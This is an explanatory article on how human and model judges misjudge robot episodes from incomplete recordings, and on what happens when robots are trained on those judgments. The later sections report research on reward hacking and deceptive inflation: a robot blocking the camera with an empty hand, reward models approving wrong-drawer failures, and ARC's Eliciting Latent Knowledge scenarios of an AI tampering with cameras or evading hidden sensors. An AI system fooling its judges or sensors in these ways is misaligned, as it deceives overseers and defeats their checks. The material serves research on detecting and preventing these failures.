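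Picking a single winner still requires weighting the criteria. Xue and colleagues set each penalty according to how often the fault occurred in failed attempts, so a fault that worries onlookers but rarely leads to failure carries a small penalty. Their raters evidently had other priorities, because removing the penalty for inaccurate positioning raised the average correlation with human ratings across the ten tasks from 0.79 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues instead tuned the weights for one of their scores to match experts' rankings. This brings the score closer to what the experts prefer as a group, but it still uses the same weights for everyone.

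Researchers can also keep the disagreement as data by storing each rater's answer with a code for who gave it. This takes almost no extra work once several people have rated an episode, but the disagreement is easily lost. Liu and colleagues store the average of their experts' scores as the label, *R2S-Eval* uses the majority vote, and the *RoboLineage* benchmark uses the answer the experts settled on after discussion. A single answer is convenient for testing an automatic judge, but an average of 3.5 could mean that every expert found the handover mediocre or that half rated it highly and half thought it dangerous.

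Individual answers are most useful when raters' disagreement is lasting. If it is mostly random, the average is the better label, and keeping each answer adds little. Even with individual answers stored, someone must still decide whose standard a robot should meet. A restaurant buying a robot for its own kitchen can define a careful handover and have raters apply that definition. A manufacturer selling to thousands of kitchens has customers who want different things, and averaging their preferences could produce a robot that is too slow for some and too rough for others.

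## How can an experiment split human judging error into its causes?

A channel ablation can use human judges as well as models. Researchers give groups of judges different amounts of information about the same episodes, then compare the groups' errors. The comparison helps show whether judges lacked a fact, overlooked it or applied a different rule.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose a robot pushes an electrical plug into a socket. An attempt succeeds if the plug stops within 0.2 millimeters of the socket's end and the robot never pushes harder than 40 newtons. The experiment could go as follows:

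1. Record 200 attempts, half of them successes, with three cameras, a microphone, a force sensor at the robot's wrist and a depth gauge in the socket.
2. Apply the rule to the readings from the force sensor and the gauge, so that every attempt has a true label before anyone watches it.
3. Teach all raters the rule and let them practice on other attempts.
4. Assign each rater at random to one display: one camera, three cameras, three cameras with a force trace, or three cameras with a force trace and sound.
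5. Give a final group no recording, only the decisive measurements in words, such as "The plug stopped 0.1 millimeters short, and the hardest push was 46 newtons."
6. Ask everyone whether the attempt succeeded and how likely they think it is that they are right.

Each rater uses only one display because someone who has seen the force trace for an attempt may remember it when judging the video alone.

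A replay with a free camera requires saved simulator state, so the experiment needs a separate set of simulated attempts. One group watches these from a fixed camera, and another chooses its own angles. Comparing the free-camera group with people who judged the real attempts would combine the effect of the camera with the effect of differences between the two sets of attempts.

Each comparison tests a different explanation for the errors. If raters do better with three cameras, or with one they can move freely, a single fixed view probably hid part of the scene or made it hard to read. The force trace shows how hard the robot pushed, which may not be visible, and the microphone picks up clicks and scrapes. When raters get the measurements in words, they have almost nothing to perceive, so their errors come mainly from how they understand and apply the rule.

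### Reading an invented result

Suppose the groups make these errors:

| What raters receive | Errors |
|---|---|
| One camera | 30% |
| Three cameras | 24% |
| Three cameras and a force trace | 15% |
| Three cameras, a force trace and sound | 13% |
| The decisive measurements in words | 8% |

The safest conclusion is that a laboratory with similar raters and tasks has good reason to add two more cameras and a force trace, since these raters made half as many errors with them.

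The single camera's channel loss may be less than the 22-point fall from 30% to 8%, because part of that fall may come from a smaller shortfall, as with the second camera in the invented grasps. A rater who sees a spike in the force trace knows when to look for a gap beside the plug, and that gap may already have been visible from the first camera.

The fall from 13% to 8% is also hard to interpret. The trace already showed the peak force, so stating it in words could only help raters use information they already had. But the cameras may not have captured a gap of a fifth of a millimeter, so stating the depth may have given raters new information.

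The two measurements determine every label, so an ideal judge would make no mistakes, and the final 8% is therefore not remaining error in the sense of the earlier formula. Raters may have misread a number, forgotten half of the rule or applied a stricter rule of their own. Asking them for their reasons would help to tell these apart. If the question had been whether the robot was careful, and a panel's majority vote had set the label, much of the 8% could have been disagreement over standards.

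### Limits on the ideal judge's error

Apart from sampling error, the ideal judge's error rate can be no higher than a trained model's. Suppose a model trained on other attempts gets 12% of the one-camera videos wrong. Channel loss is then at most 12 points. Raters' error rate fell by 17 points between one camera and the fullest display, so at least 5 of those points came from raters making better use of the evidence.

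For familiar robots, a model's accuracy can already put a useful upper limit on an ideal judge's error. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot episodes to judge an attempt from ten frames, plus final frames from any other cameras. On 268 new episodes of one type of arm, the model's balanced accuracy was 95.2%. An ideal judge given the same frames would therefore have a balanced error of at most about 5%, so a person with a balanced error of 15% would have a shortfall of at least 10 points.

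The limit is less strict for unfamiliar robots. On 459 episodes from laboratories and robots not in its training data, the model rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model that Chen started from.

To show that a camera caused errors, researchers need pairs of attempts that look identical on camera but have different outcomes, which they can build in a simulator. An arm might follow the same path into a loose socket and a tight one, exceeding 40 newtons only in the tight one. If 20 such pairs make up 40 of 200 attempts, even an ideal judge errs on at least 10% of the set. That figure applies only to the constructed set, since ordinary attempts may include few such pairs.

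Psychologists already compare people with models to study how we read intentions from movement. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) showed 20 people videos of someone reaching for a bottle. Each video stopped at the end of the reach, and viewers said whether the person meant to drink or pour. A model given 64 measurements of each movement classified all 60 reaches correctly, while the viewers did well but not perfectly. A second model, fitted to each viewer's answers, estimated which features that viewer had used. Most viewers used the height of the wrist, but only a few used the sideways angle of the hand.

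This design measures both what a movement contains and what a person takes from it. But the model's measurements came from motion tracking, which can capture details that a video lacks, so some of the gap between model and viewers could be channel loss. A model with 64 inputs can also fit 60 examples perfectly by chance, so its accuracy on examples left out of the fitting is the more important test. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, had already found that observers relied on only a subset of the informative features.

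Some of this research comes close to a channel ablation. *The visible face of intention* describes experiments that stop a video at different points to find out when viewers pick up useful information. In badminton, for example, experts can predict how deep a stroke will go from movements made before the racket hits the shuttle, while less skilled players are not attuned to those movements. *Action prediction in psychosis* adds a separate model for each stopping point to estimate how much information was still available to the viewers.

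Such comparisons work only if people are asked for the judgment directly. *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* (Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) tracked 76 people playing rock-paper-scissors. A classifier identified a player's move from wrist movements 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The opponents' choices were consistent with the classifier's reading 39.2% of the time. The gap between 47.6% and 39.2% doesn't show how much the opponents failed to see, because they were trying to win and also drew on the results of earlier games.

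### Leniency and sensitivity

An error rate hides whether raters approve too much or too little. Suppose the one-camera group approves 85 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 100 failures, for 60 errors in all. Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish successes from failures, called sensitivity ($d'$), from how readily they answer "success", called the criterion ($c$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

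$H$ is the share of successes that raters approve, and $F$ is the share of failures they approve. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Here $d'$ is about 1.16 and $c$ is about −0.46. A negative $c$ means the raters are lenient.

If the same raters became neutral without seeing anything more clearly, they would approve about 72% of successes and 28% of failures, and their error rate would fall from 30% to 28%. A new display that only made people more cautious could therefore seem to have supplied information. The formulas assume that raters' impressions of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal variance. Researchers can check this assumption using the raters' stated probabilities.

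Another way to limit bias is to show raters a success and a failure together and ask which one succeeded. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a university teaching page, uses signal detection theory to explain why this forced choice is less open to bias. Raters only have to pick the stronger of two impressions, so it doesn't matter how strong an impression they usually need before they answer "success". With a sensitivity of 1.16, they would choose correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for single videos in this example. The score is higher because raters see two recordings instead of one, so researchers shouldn't compare error rates between the two kinds of question.

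### Showing each episode twice

Showing raters the same recording twice, as in the study of vets, measures how often they change their verdict without new evidence. In laboratory tasks that hide a faint signal in noise, people typically repeat their answer only about three times in four.

Suppose the one-camera raters repeat their verdict on 82% of videos. If they have a settled answer for each video and depart from it with the same probability $\varepsilon$ every time, then

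$$1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 0.82$$

and $\varepsilon$ is 10%. Without these slips, their error rate would be 25% instead of 30%.

However, the same 82% could come from raters who are completely steady on 64% of the videos and guess on the other 36%. Guesses would then account for 18 of the 30 points of error, not 5. Showing some videos four or five times would help distinguish the two patterns. Guessing adds nothing to the shortfall when a recording makes success and failure equally likely, because an ideal judge would also be wrong half the time.

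White and Burge (2024) used repeated presentation in *Sources of uncertainty in human stereo-depth perception in natural images and scenes*. Three people, two of them the researchers, each judged depth in 10,000 pairs of small 3D images, then judged them all again. As the images became more natural, differences between images accounted for a larger share of the limit on performance, and random variation within each person accounted for a smaller share. The images also affected all three people in very similar ways.

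Errors that a person repeats and other people share probably come from the recording or from a habit that people have in common. They may still not be channel loss (information missing from the recording), because everyone can miss the same visible cue.

The gap between showings should be long enough for raters to forget their answers. For *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, an annotator marked moments of contact in 16 robot executions and repeated the work at least 24 hours later. The two sets of marks differed by 0.052 seconds on average. This shows that the annotator was consistent, though both sets of marks could still be wrong.

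### How raters weigh the cues

Showing a rater the same recording repeatedly measures their consistency, but a consistent rater can still rely on the wrong evidence. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model compares the weight a person gives each cue with the weight it should have. It works best with graded estimates, such as how many millimeters the plug is from the end of the socket. For that estimate, the cues might be the visible gap, how suddenly the plug stops and how loud the click is.

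The model describes both the true value $Y_e$ and the rater's estimate $Y_s$ as weighted sums of the same cues:

$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \sum_j \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

$X_j$ is the value of cue $j$, $\beta_{e,j}$ is the weight that best predicts the truth, and $\beta_{s,j}$ is the weight that best predicts the rater's estimates. The terms $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are whatever the cues leave unexplained. The lens model equation then breaks down the rater's accuracy:

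$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $r_a$ is the correlation between the estimates and the true values.
- $R_e$ is how well the weighted cues predict the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well the weighted cues predict the rater's estimates, which reflects consistency.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums, which is high when the rater gives the cues suitable weights.
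- $C$ is the correlation between $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$. It rises above zero if, for example, the rater uses a helpful cue that the researchers left out.

Suppose $R_e$ is 0.9, $G$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $C$ is zero. The rater's accuracy is then about 0.50. It would rise to only 0.56 if the cues predicted the truth perfectly, but to 0.72 if the rater were perfectly consistent. In this case, averaging each rater's repeated estimates would probably help more than a better camera.

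*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks. Average accuracy was 0.55, and the averages for $R_e$, $R_s$ and $G$ were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. Replacing each judge with the weighted sum fitted to that judge's own estimates would have raised average accuracy to 0.64, because a formula applies the same weights every time. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* covered 43 tasks and found a lower average accuracy of 0.42, so the typical level depends on which tasks researchers include.

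People also seem to weigh cues less well when there are more of them. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $G$ of 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in tasks with two or three. Adding displays to a robot recording could therefore raise $R_e$ but lower $G$.

The equation doesn't directly measure the ideal judge's error, because $R_e$ covers only weighted sums of the cues the researchers listed. An ideal judge might use other evidence, or treat a loud click as a good sign only when no gap is visible.

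### Channels that overlap

Channels can provide overlapping information, as sight and touch did when models predicted the outcome of grasps. In the invented experiment, three cameras cut errors from 30% to 24%, and adding the force trace cut them to 15%. Suppose another group receives one camera and the force trace, and gets 18% wrong. The force trace then reduces errors by 12 points if it is added first and 9 if it is added second, while the extra cameras reduce them by 6 points if added first and 3 if added second.

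Averaging over both orders gives the force trace 10.5 points and the cameras 4.5, which add up to the total fall of 15. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of order, but it requires a group for every combination of channels. Two optional channels require four groups, three require eight and five require 32.

The average can also be the wrong number for a decision. A laboratory that already has three cameras should expect the force trace to remove 9 points, not the average of 10.5. The average splits the drop in real raters' errors, not the drop in channel loss.

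*Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) shows this kind of overlap in robot policies. It tests wide-angle and narrower wrist cameras, each with and without a camera on the robot's head. The head camera added little when wide-angle wrist cameras already showed most of what mattered on a tabletop, but it could help when narrower wrist cameras missed part of the layout.

### How many raters and episodes?

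Suppose two groups of $k$ raters judge the same $n$ episodes with different displays. The variance of the measured difference $D$ between their error rates is roughly

$$\text{Var}(D) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nk}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the new display's effect across episodes, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of error rates across raters, and $\sigma^2$ is the remaining variance of a single verdict.

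For illustration, suppose $\tau$ is 25 percentage points, $\sigma_r$ is 8 points and $\sigma^2$ is 0.15. With 20 raters per group and 200 episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 6.3 points. The fall from 24% to 15% exceeds that margin, but the fall from 30% to 24% does not and could be chance. Using 80 raters per group would reduce the margin to 4.3 points, while keeping 20 raters and using 800 episodes would reduce it to 5.3. Neither change would be enough to confirm the 2-point gain from sound.

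Treating the 4,000 verdicts in each group as independent would be a serious mistake, because one careless rater affects 200 verdicts and one confusing episode affects all the raters. It would give a margin of only about 1.9 points. When Zhang and colleagues tested their contact score on people, they resampled both raters and videos and obtained a 95% interval from 88.6% to 99.2% for how often people chose the robot with the higher score. Treating the judgments as independent would have given about 92% to 97%, which is half as wide.

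The best balance between raters and episodes also depends on cost. In *Cost-efficient observation of working postures from video recordings*, Mathiassen, Liv and Wahlström (2012) used data on how hairdressers hold their arms to simulate 160 strategies with different numbers of videos and repeated observations. For a given budget, four observers watching the available videos gave more precise results than one observer watching more videos, although using one observer was more common.

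That result may not apply to robots. A laboratory with a robot that resets its own workspace may record another hundred attempts cheaply, while filming a hairdresser's working day is expensive. The purpose of the study also matters. Eight raters gave Xue and colleagues a stable average score, but eight people are a small sample for estimating how often people in general make mistakes, even if they watch many videos.

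Each rater could also use several displays, with different episodes on each. This would cancel differences in raters' overall skill and reduce the number of people needed. But raters who have studied force traces may learn what a hard push looks like, then do better on later videos without a trace.

### Fair displays and fair labels

The robot's operator may notice a sudden resistance without effort, but a rater who sees the force plotted has to find the spike on a graph, match it to a moment in the video and know whether 40 newtons is a lot. If the graph doesn't reduce errors, the forces may be uninformative, or people may be bad at reading the graph. To help separate these explanations, another group could feel the recorded force through a handheld device. If that group did better than the group with the graph, and both displays carried the same detail, the difference would come from how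 the force was presented.

Raters also need practice with a new display, or the experiment will measure their unfamiliarity with it. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback was information about how the cues relate to the right answer. During practice, raters could learn how high the force usually rises when a plug jams, instead of hearing only whether each verdict was correct. All groups should have the same opportunity to learn, and researchers should check that accuracy has leveled off before the test begins.

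A rule based on instrument readings can define success too narrowly. The rule for the plug doesn't cover bent pins, so the experiment would mark a rater wrong for rejecting an attempt because of one. Researchers can look for such problems by having experts review the attempts that most raters judged differently from the instruments. If the experts agree with the raters, the researchers should change the rule and test the new one on fresh episodes.

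### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have taken human judges of robot episodes through all of these steps, but the best precedents cover parts of the problem.

In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, Smith and Vul (2013) separated two sources of error in people's predictions. In a game like Pong, 52 students used a paddle to catch a ball that disappeared behind a rectangle partway through its flight. The researchers varied how far the hidden ball traveled and whether it bounced zero, one or two times. Students caught 69% of the balls on the shortest path without bounces and 32% on the longest path with two bounces.

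The ball moved at a constant speed and bounced perfectly, so the visible part of its path determined where it would end up. Nearly all the errors were therefore shortfall. To split these errors further, Smith and Vul built a model with noise in how people saw the ball's starting position and direction, and noise in how they imagined its later movement. They fitted versions of the model to three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The students' main difficulty was working out how the ball would move next, since a version with noise only in the imagined movement did almost as well as the full model, while a version with noise only in the starting view did much worse.

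The students also placed the paddle too close to the middle of the screen, which neither kind of noise explained. Smith and Vul attributed this to an expectation that the ball would end up there. The experiment could not perfectly separate errors in seeing from errors in imagining, because noise in the imagined movement could mimic errors in seeing the ball's initial direction. It could still separate them reasonably well because an extra bounce makes prediction harder without changing the student's view of the start. An experiment on robot recordings could likewise make the reasoning harder while leaving the recording equally clear.

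Among robot studies, *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating these causes. In the experiment, 42 people compared pairs of simulated attempts to move a can and chose the better attempt in each pair. Half saw only the two videos. The rest also had charts of unusual features, which could include the robot's peak force, and buttons for jumping to key moments such as collisions. Ten pairs appeared twice. People with only the videos repeated their choice 79% of the time, compared with 89% for people who also had the charts and buttons.

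This suggests that better displays can make raters more consistent, but it doesn't show that the force data helped. The fuller system also chose which pairs to show and in what order, so its repeated pairs may have been easier. It praised people for consistent answers and suggested a break after inconsistent ones, which could have encouraged them to remember their earlier choices. The pairs had no true labels, so someone who always preferred the faster robot could have been perfectly consistent while ignoring everything else. The fuller system took 39% longer to use, and people who used it were not significantly more confident.

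In interviews before the main study, people told Lyu and colleagues that they couldn't see contact force in the videos but would consider it if they had the information. There is even less evidence on sound. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) describes an online study in which 182 people watched videos of five robots with or without the robots' sounds. The study collected people's opinions of the robots but did not test whether sound helped them judge a task correctly.

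A first test wouldn't need new robots. The annotators in *R2S-Eval* judged force control from video alone, and a similar study could also give half of its annotators a force trace. Human raters could also judge the assembly attempts that the models tested by Navasardyan and colleagues misjudged, with and without the force and sound recordings that those models never received.

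## What happens when robots are trained on judgments made from incomplete recordings?

A channel ablation measures errors on a fixed set of episodes. Training changes that set, because the policy learns to repeat whatever the judge approved. A behavior that the judge wrongly approves once in a hundred episodes can therefore become the robot's usual behavior. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically when incomplete recordings cause training to go wrong.

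### Rewarding what the judge believes

In their model, the judge sees only a recording, forms a belief about which episodes could have produced it, and tends to choose the recording with the higher expected value. The standard training method treats that choice as a comparison of the episodes themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it ends up learning this quantity, the observed return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P(o \mid s)}\Big[\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')\Big]$$

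Here $s$ is what physically happened, $o$ is the recording of it, and $G(s')$ is the true value of a possible episode $s'$. The judge gives $s'$ probability $B(s' \mid o)$ after watching the recording. The observed return is the average value of the episodes the judge thinks could have produced the recording, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose an attempt to grasp a cup is worth 10 points if the robot holds the cup and 0 if it doesn't. When the robot reaches from the side, the camera shows the outcome, and the robot succeeds 60% of the time. The true value and the observed return both average 6 points.

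The robot can also hold its empty hand between the camera and the cup, much as the simulated hand did in 2017. This position is worth 0, but a judge who thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding the cup gives it 8. Training therefore replaces real grasps with false ones. If the judge put that chance below 60%, the robot would score higher by reaching from the side.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if, on average, the judge overestimates its episodes by more and its observed return is higher. The definition doesn't require any intent from the robot.

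A judge who is too suspicious of what a recording hides can also train the robot to choose a worse approach. Suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 points, and reaching from the front hides the cup but succeeds 90% of the time. The front approach is then worth 9 points on average, but a judge who gives a hidden grasp only a 50% chance of success credits it with 5. Training therefore favors the side approach, which earns 6 visible points, although it fails four times as often. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means that the judge underestimates the learned policy by less than a reference policy, but the learned policy's true value is lower. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing past work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

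Their main theorem applies when a given episode always produces the same recording. In that case, a policy that is the best by observed return but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is the best by true value but not by observed return.

The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average observed return, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ the average amounts by which the judge overestimates and underestimates its episodes. Then

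$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises apparent performance, $J_{\text{obs}}$, and lowers true performance, $J$, so the gap between them grows. This can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

The theorem doesn't quantify the value the robot loses, which could be very little. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest observed return, which real training may not do. On the other hand, Lang and colleagues consider their model of the judge optimistic, since real people also make mistakes about things they can see.

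### Allowing for what the judge could see

One possible fix is to include what the judge saw and would have believed in the training method's inputs. The method can then look for values that explain the judge's choices, given those beliefs, and apply those values to what physically happened. This requires access to the physical facts during training, which a simulator can supply.

Sometimes the choices don't contain enough information. In the cup example, let $h$ be the value of a hidden real grasp and $e$ the value of a hidden empty hand. The trusting judge's choices reveal only their average:

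$$0.8h + 0.2e = 8$$

The true values, 10 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and 20, which would make the robot prefer an empty hand. More comparisons of the same recordings can't rule out the wrong values, because the two outcomes look identical in them.

Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much remains unknown. Write the judge's beliefs as a matrix $B$, and let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up rewards for individual moments into values for whole episodes. The remaining ambiguity is

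$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

This is the set of changes to the episodes' values that some set of rewards for individual moments could produce and that average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every recording. If the only such change is zero, the judge's choices determine the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

The ambiguity about the cup disappears if we can assume that holding it is worth the same whether or not the camera can see it. Comparisons of unblocked recordings then show that a held cup is worth 10 points more than an empty hand, and the training method can apply that difference to the hidden outcomes.

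Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four small simulated problems in which a software agent installed programs and a simulated judge read the log. The agent could hide error messages or fill the log with unwanted detail. The standard method found the best policy in none of the four problems, while the method that accounted for what the judge could see found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained.

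With a real judge, someone would also have to estimate $B$, which is difficult because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible physical history. A rough estimate may be enough in some cases, since Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, some of the values that fit the judge's choices can lead to a worse policy than the standard method would.

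### How a rare blind spot becomes common

Training also changes how useful a sensor is. Suppose that before training, the robot's hand blocks the camera in 20 of 1,000 episodes and is empty in 4 of those 20. A judge who approves all 20 makes only 4 mistakes, so a second camera tested at this stage would seem hardly worth buying. If the robot then trains against this judge until it blocks the camera with an empty hand in 900 of 1,000 episodes, the second camera would prevent 900 mistakes.

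By the earlier definitions, these 900 errors are mostly shortfall, because an ideal judge would know the trained robot's habits and reject every recording in which the view is blocked. But a real judge who adopted that rule would also reject real grasps hidden by the hand. The judge could also push the robot toward overjustification, and a second camera avoids both problems.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured this kind of growth in robots trained with learned visual rewards, which are models that score an episode from camera images and an instruction. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. Before training with these rewards, it succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and made this mistake in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training.

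| Source of reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a visual reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with altered images (explained below) | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement with either visual reward. The problem also appeared on a real arm. Over 120 trials for each kind of policy, training with Robometer raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5%, but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

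Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognize because the robot made little progress. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original policy. The best policy under those terms changes the probability of each episode $\tau$ as follows:

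$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of episode becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all episodes. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all episodes. Successes and wrong-drawer failures should therefore both become more common.

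As a rough illustration, suppose every episode scored the average for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5. Successes would rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. The real training runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-drawer failures.

A wrong behavior can therefore spread even if the judge slightly prefers the right one, because the wrong behavior only has to score better than what the robot would otherwise have done. If the wrong behavior scores highest, strong training can make it replace successful behavior too, as happened in some of Luo and colleagues' other runs.

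When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes that opened the middle one. The images showed which drawer was open, so these were errors of judgment rather than the result of missing information. More cameras might not have helped, because the model failed to connect the instruction with the right drawer.

The explanation also leads to a test that developers can run before training:

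1. Record episodes from the untrained policy.
2. Label each one a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score them all with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the episodes they could replace.

This took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. In one of those seven, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy. They predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the decoy more often. The robot went from stacking the decoy in 20% of episodes to 69% in that arrangement, and to zero in the other two.

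The test can detect a failure only if someone has thought of it and labeled it, and if the untrained policy produces it at least occasionally. It would miss a trick that first appears halfway through training.

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward using simulator state. After each episode, they moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. An episode in which the robot had opened only the upper drawer then looked as though nothing had happened. The repair nearly eliminated the growth in wrong-drawer failures. In the stacking task, it reduced decoy stacks to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. It needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene.

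### Would enough sensors solve the problem?

Adding a sensor can close a known blind spot, but a capable system might find another. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines what happens when the search for blind spots becomes very powerful. In a typical example, one AI model predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted images look good to people. Some of those actions would protect the diamond, but others would tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only seemed safe.

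The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, since it needs to predict what the cameras will show afterward. The report is about how to train the model to reveal that information even though people watching the cameras can't check its answer. The center's *ELK prize results* points out that a model that has learned to imitate a human judge will describe two outcomes identically if they produce identical images.

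The obvious reply is to install more sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several versions of this idea.

Developers could keep some sensors out of training and use them only for checking. A policy that learned to fool the training cameras would have no obvious reason to fool a hidden microphone. The center replies that a capable system might notice the extra sensors or infer their locations from people's past behavior. A model trained to answer questions could also learn to predict every sensor's reading and give the answer a person would infer from all the readings.

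Another proposal is to train a model to predict what any sensor would show, including sensors nobody has installed. People could then ask for views from hundreds of imaginary cameras. But the training data would come only from sensors that existed, so the model might not give sensible answers about the others. If the system would have found and disabled a camera in that position, even a correct prediction would show a tampered image.

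People could also investigate afterward, for example by following another AI's instructions to build an X-ray machine and scan the vault. This fails if the tampering has also compromised their instruments, or if the AI that designs the experiment uses it to create convincing false evidence.

The center claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some of its examples, such as tiny machines that replace everything in the room with convincing copies, are far beyond what any current robot can do. These examples show that no fixed set of sensors is guaranteed to work in every case, but a second camera may still be useful for a robot arm.

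Independent measurements already work well in simpler settings. Luo and colleagues detected the wrong-drawer failures by using simulator state that the reward models never received. But such a check is hard to keep independent. If developers repeatedly keep only the policies that pass it, they also select for any that pass for the wrong reason.

### Demonstrations can lose the same facts

Learning from demonstrations avoids some of this pressure because the policy copies recorded actions instead of searching for actions that a judge rates highly. If the demonstrator never holds up an empty hand to block the camera, ordinary copying won't teach the robot to do it. Someone may still have to decide which demonstrations are good enough to copy, but a mistake there adds a bad example without making the policy search for more like it.

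A recording that leaves out force can still cause problems for a robot policy trained on it. If a person pressed harder on a plug after feeling it catch, the policy has to learn to push harder without the force signal that prompted the person to do so.

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested how much touch adds when a robot learns from demonstrations. Every policy used images from a scene camera and a robot's-eye camera. Some also used images from a wrist camera, readings from pressure-sensitive finger pads, or both. The table shows the success rate of each combination over 60 real trials.

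| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch did better than the wrist camera on every task, although the difference on the plug task could be due to chance. In the wiping task, the robot picked up the eraser in 23 trials with the basic cameras alone and in 48 with touch added. Touch also helped after the pickup, with the robot finishing the job in 43 of those 48 trials, compared with 13 of the 23 without touch.

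Touch mattered less when the cameras captured most of the information the robot needed. When the robot already had a wrist camera, adding touch left its success rate at placing a rigid block unchanged at 60%. Success at placing a sponge rose from 76% to 88%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues used one type of robot and trained each policy only once, so some differences may come from chance variation in training.

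Two other studies removed force readings from policies that also used cameras. Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame*, retrained simulated robots without force readings on three assembly tasks. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ForceFlow*, compared versions of a policy with and without force readings in 20 real-world trials per task. The table shows the assembly results for the condition with the largest error in the robot's estimate of where the parts were.

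| Task | With force | Without force |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 96.6% | 78.1% |
| Threading a nut (simulated) | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Meshing a gear (simulated) | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Stamping a stack of paper | 85% | 20% |
| Pressing a sanitizer pump | 90% | 0% |
| Wiping a curved vase | 65% | 30% |
| Wiping a flat whiteboard | 100% | 100% |

Chang and colleagues also tested smaller position errors. Across these conditions, removing force reduced performance by 12 to 18 percentage points for the peg, 5 to 8 for the nut and at most about 1 for the gear. The peg had the tightest fit of the three, with only 0.114 millimeters of clearance on each side. Its results without force varied by 10 to 15 points between training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

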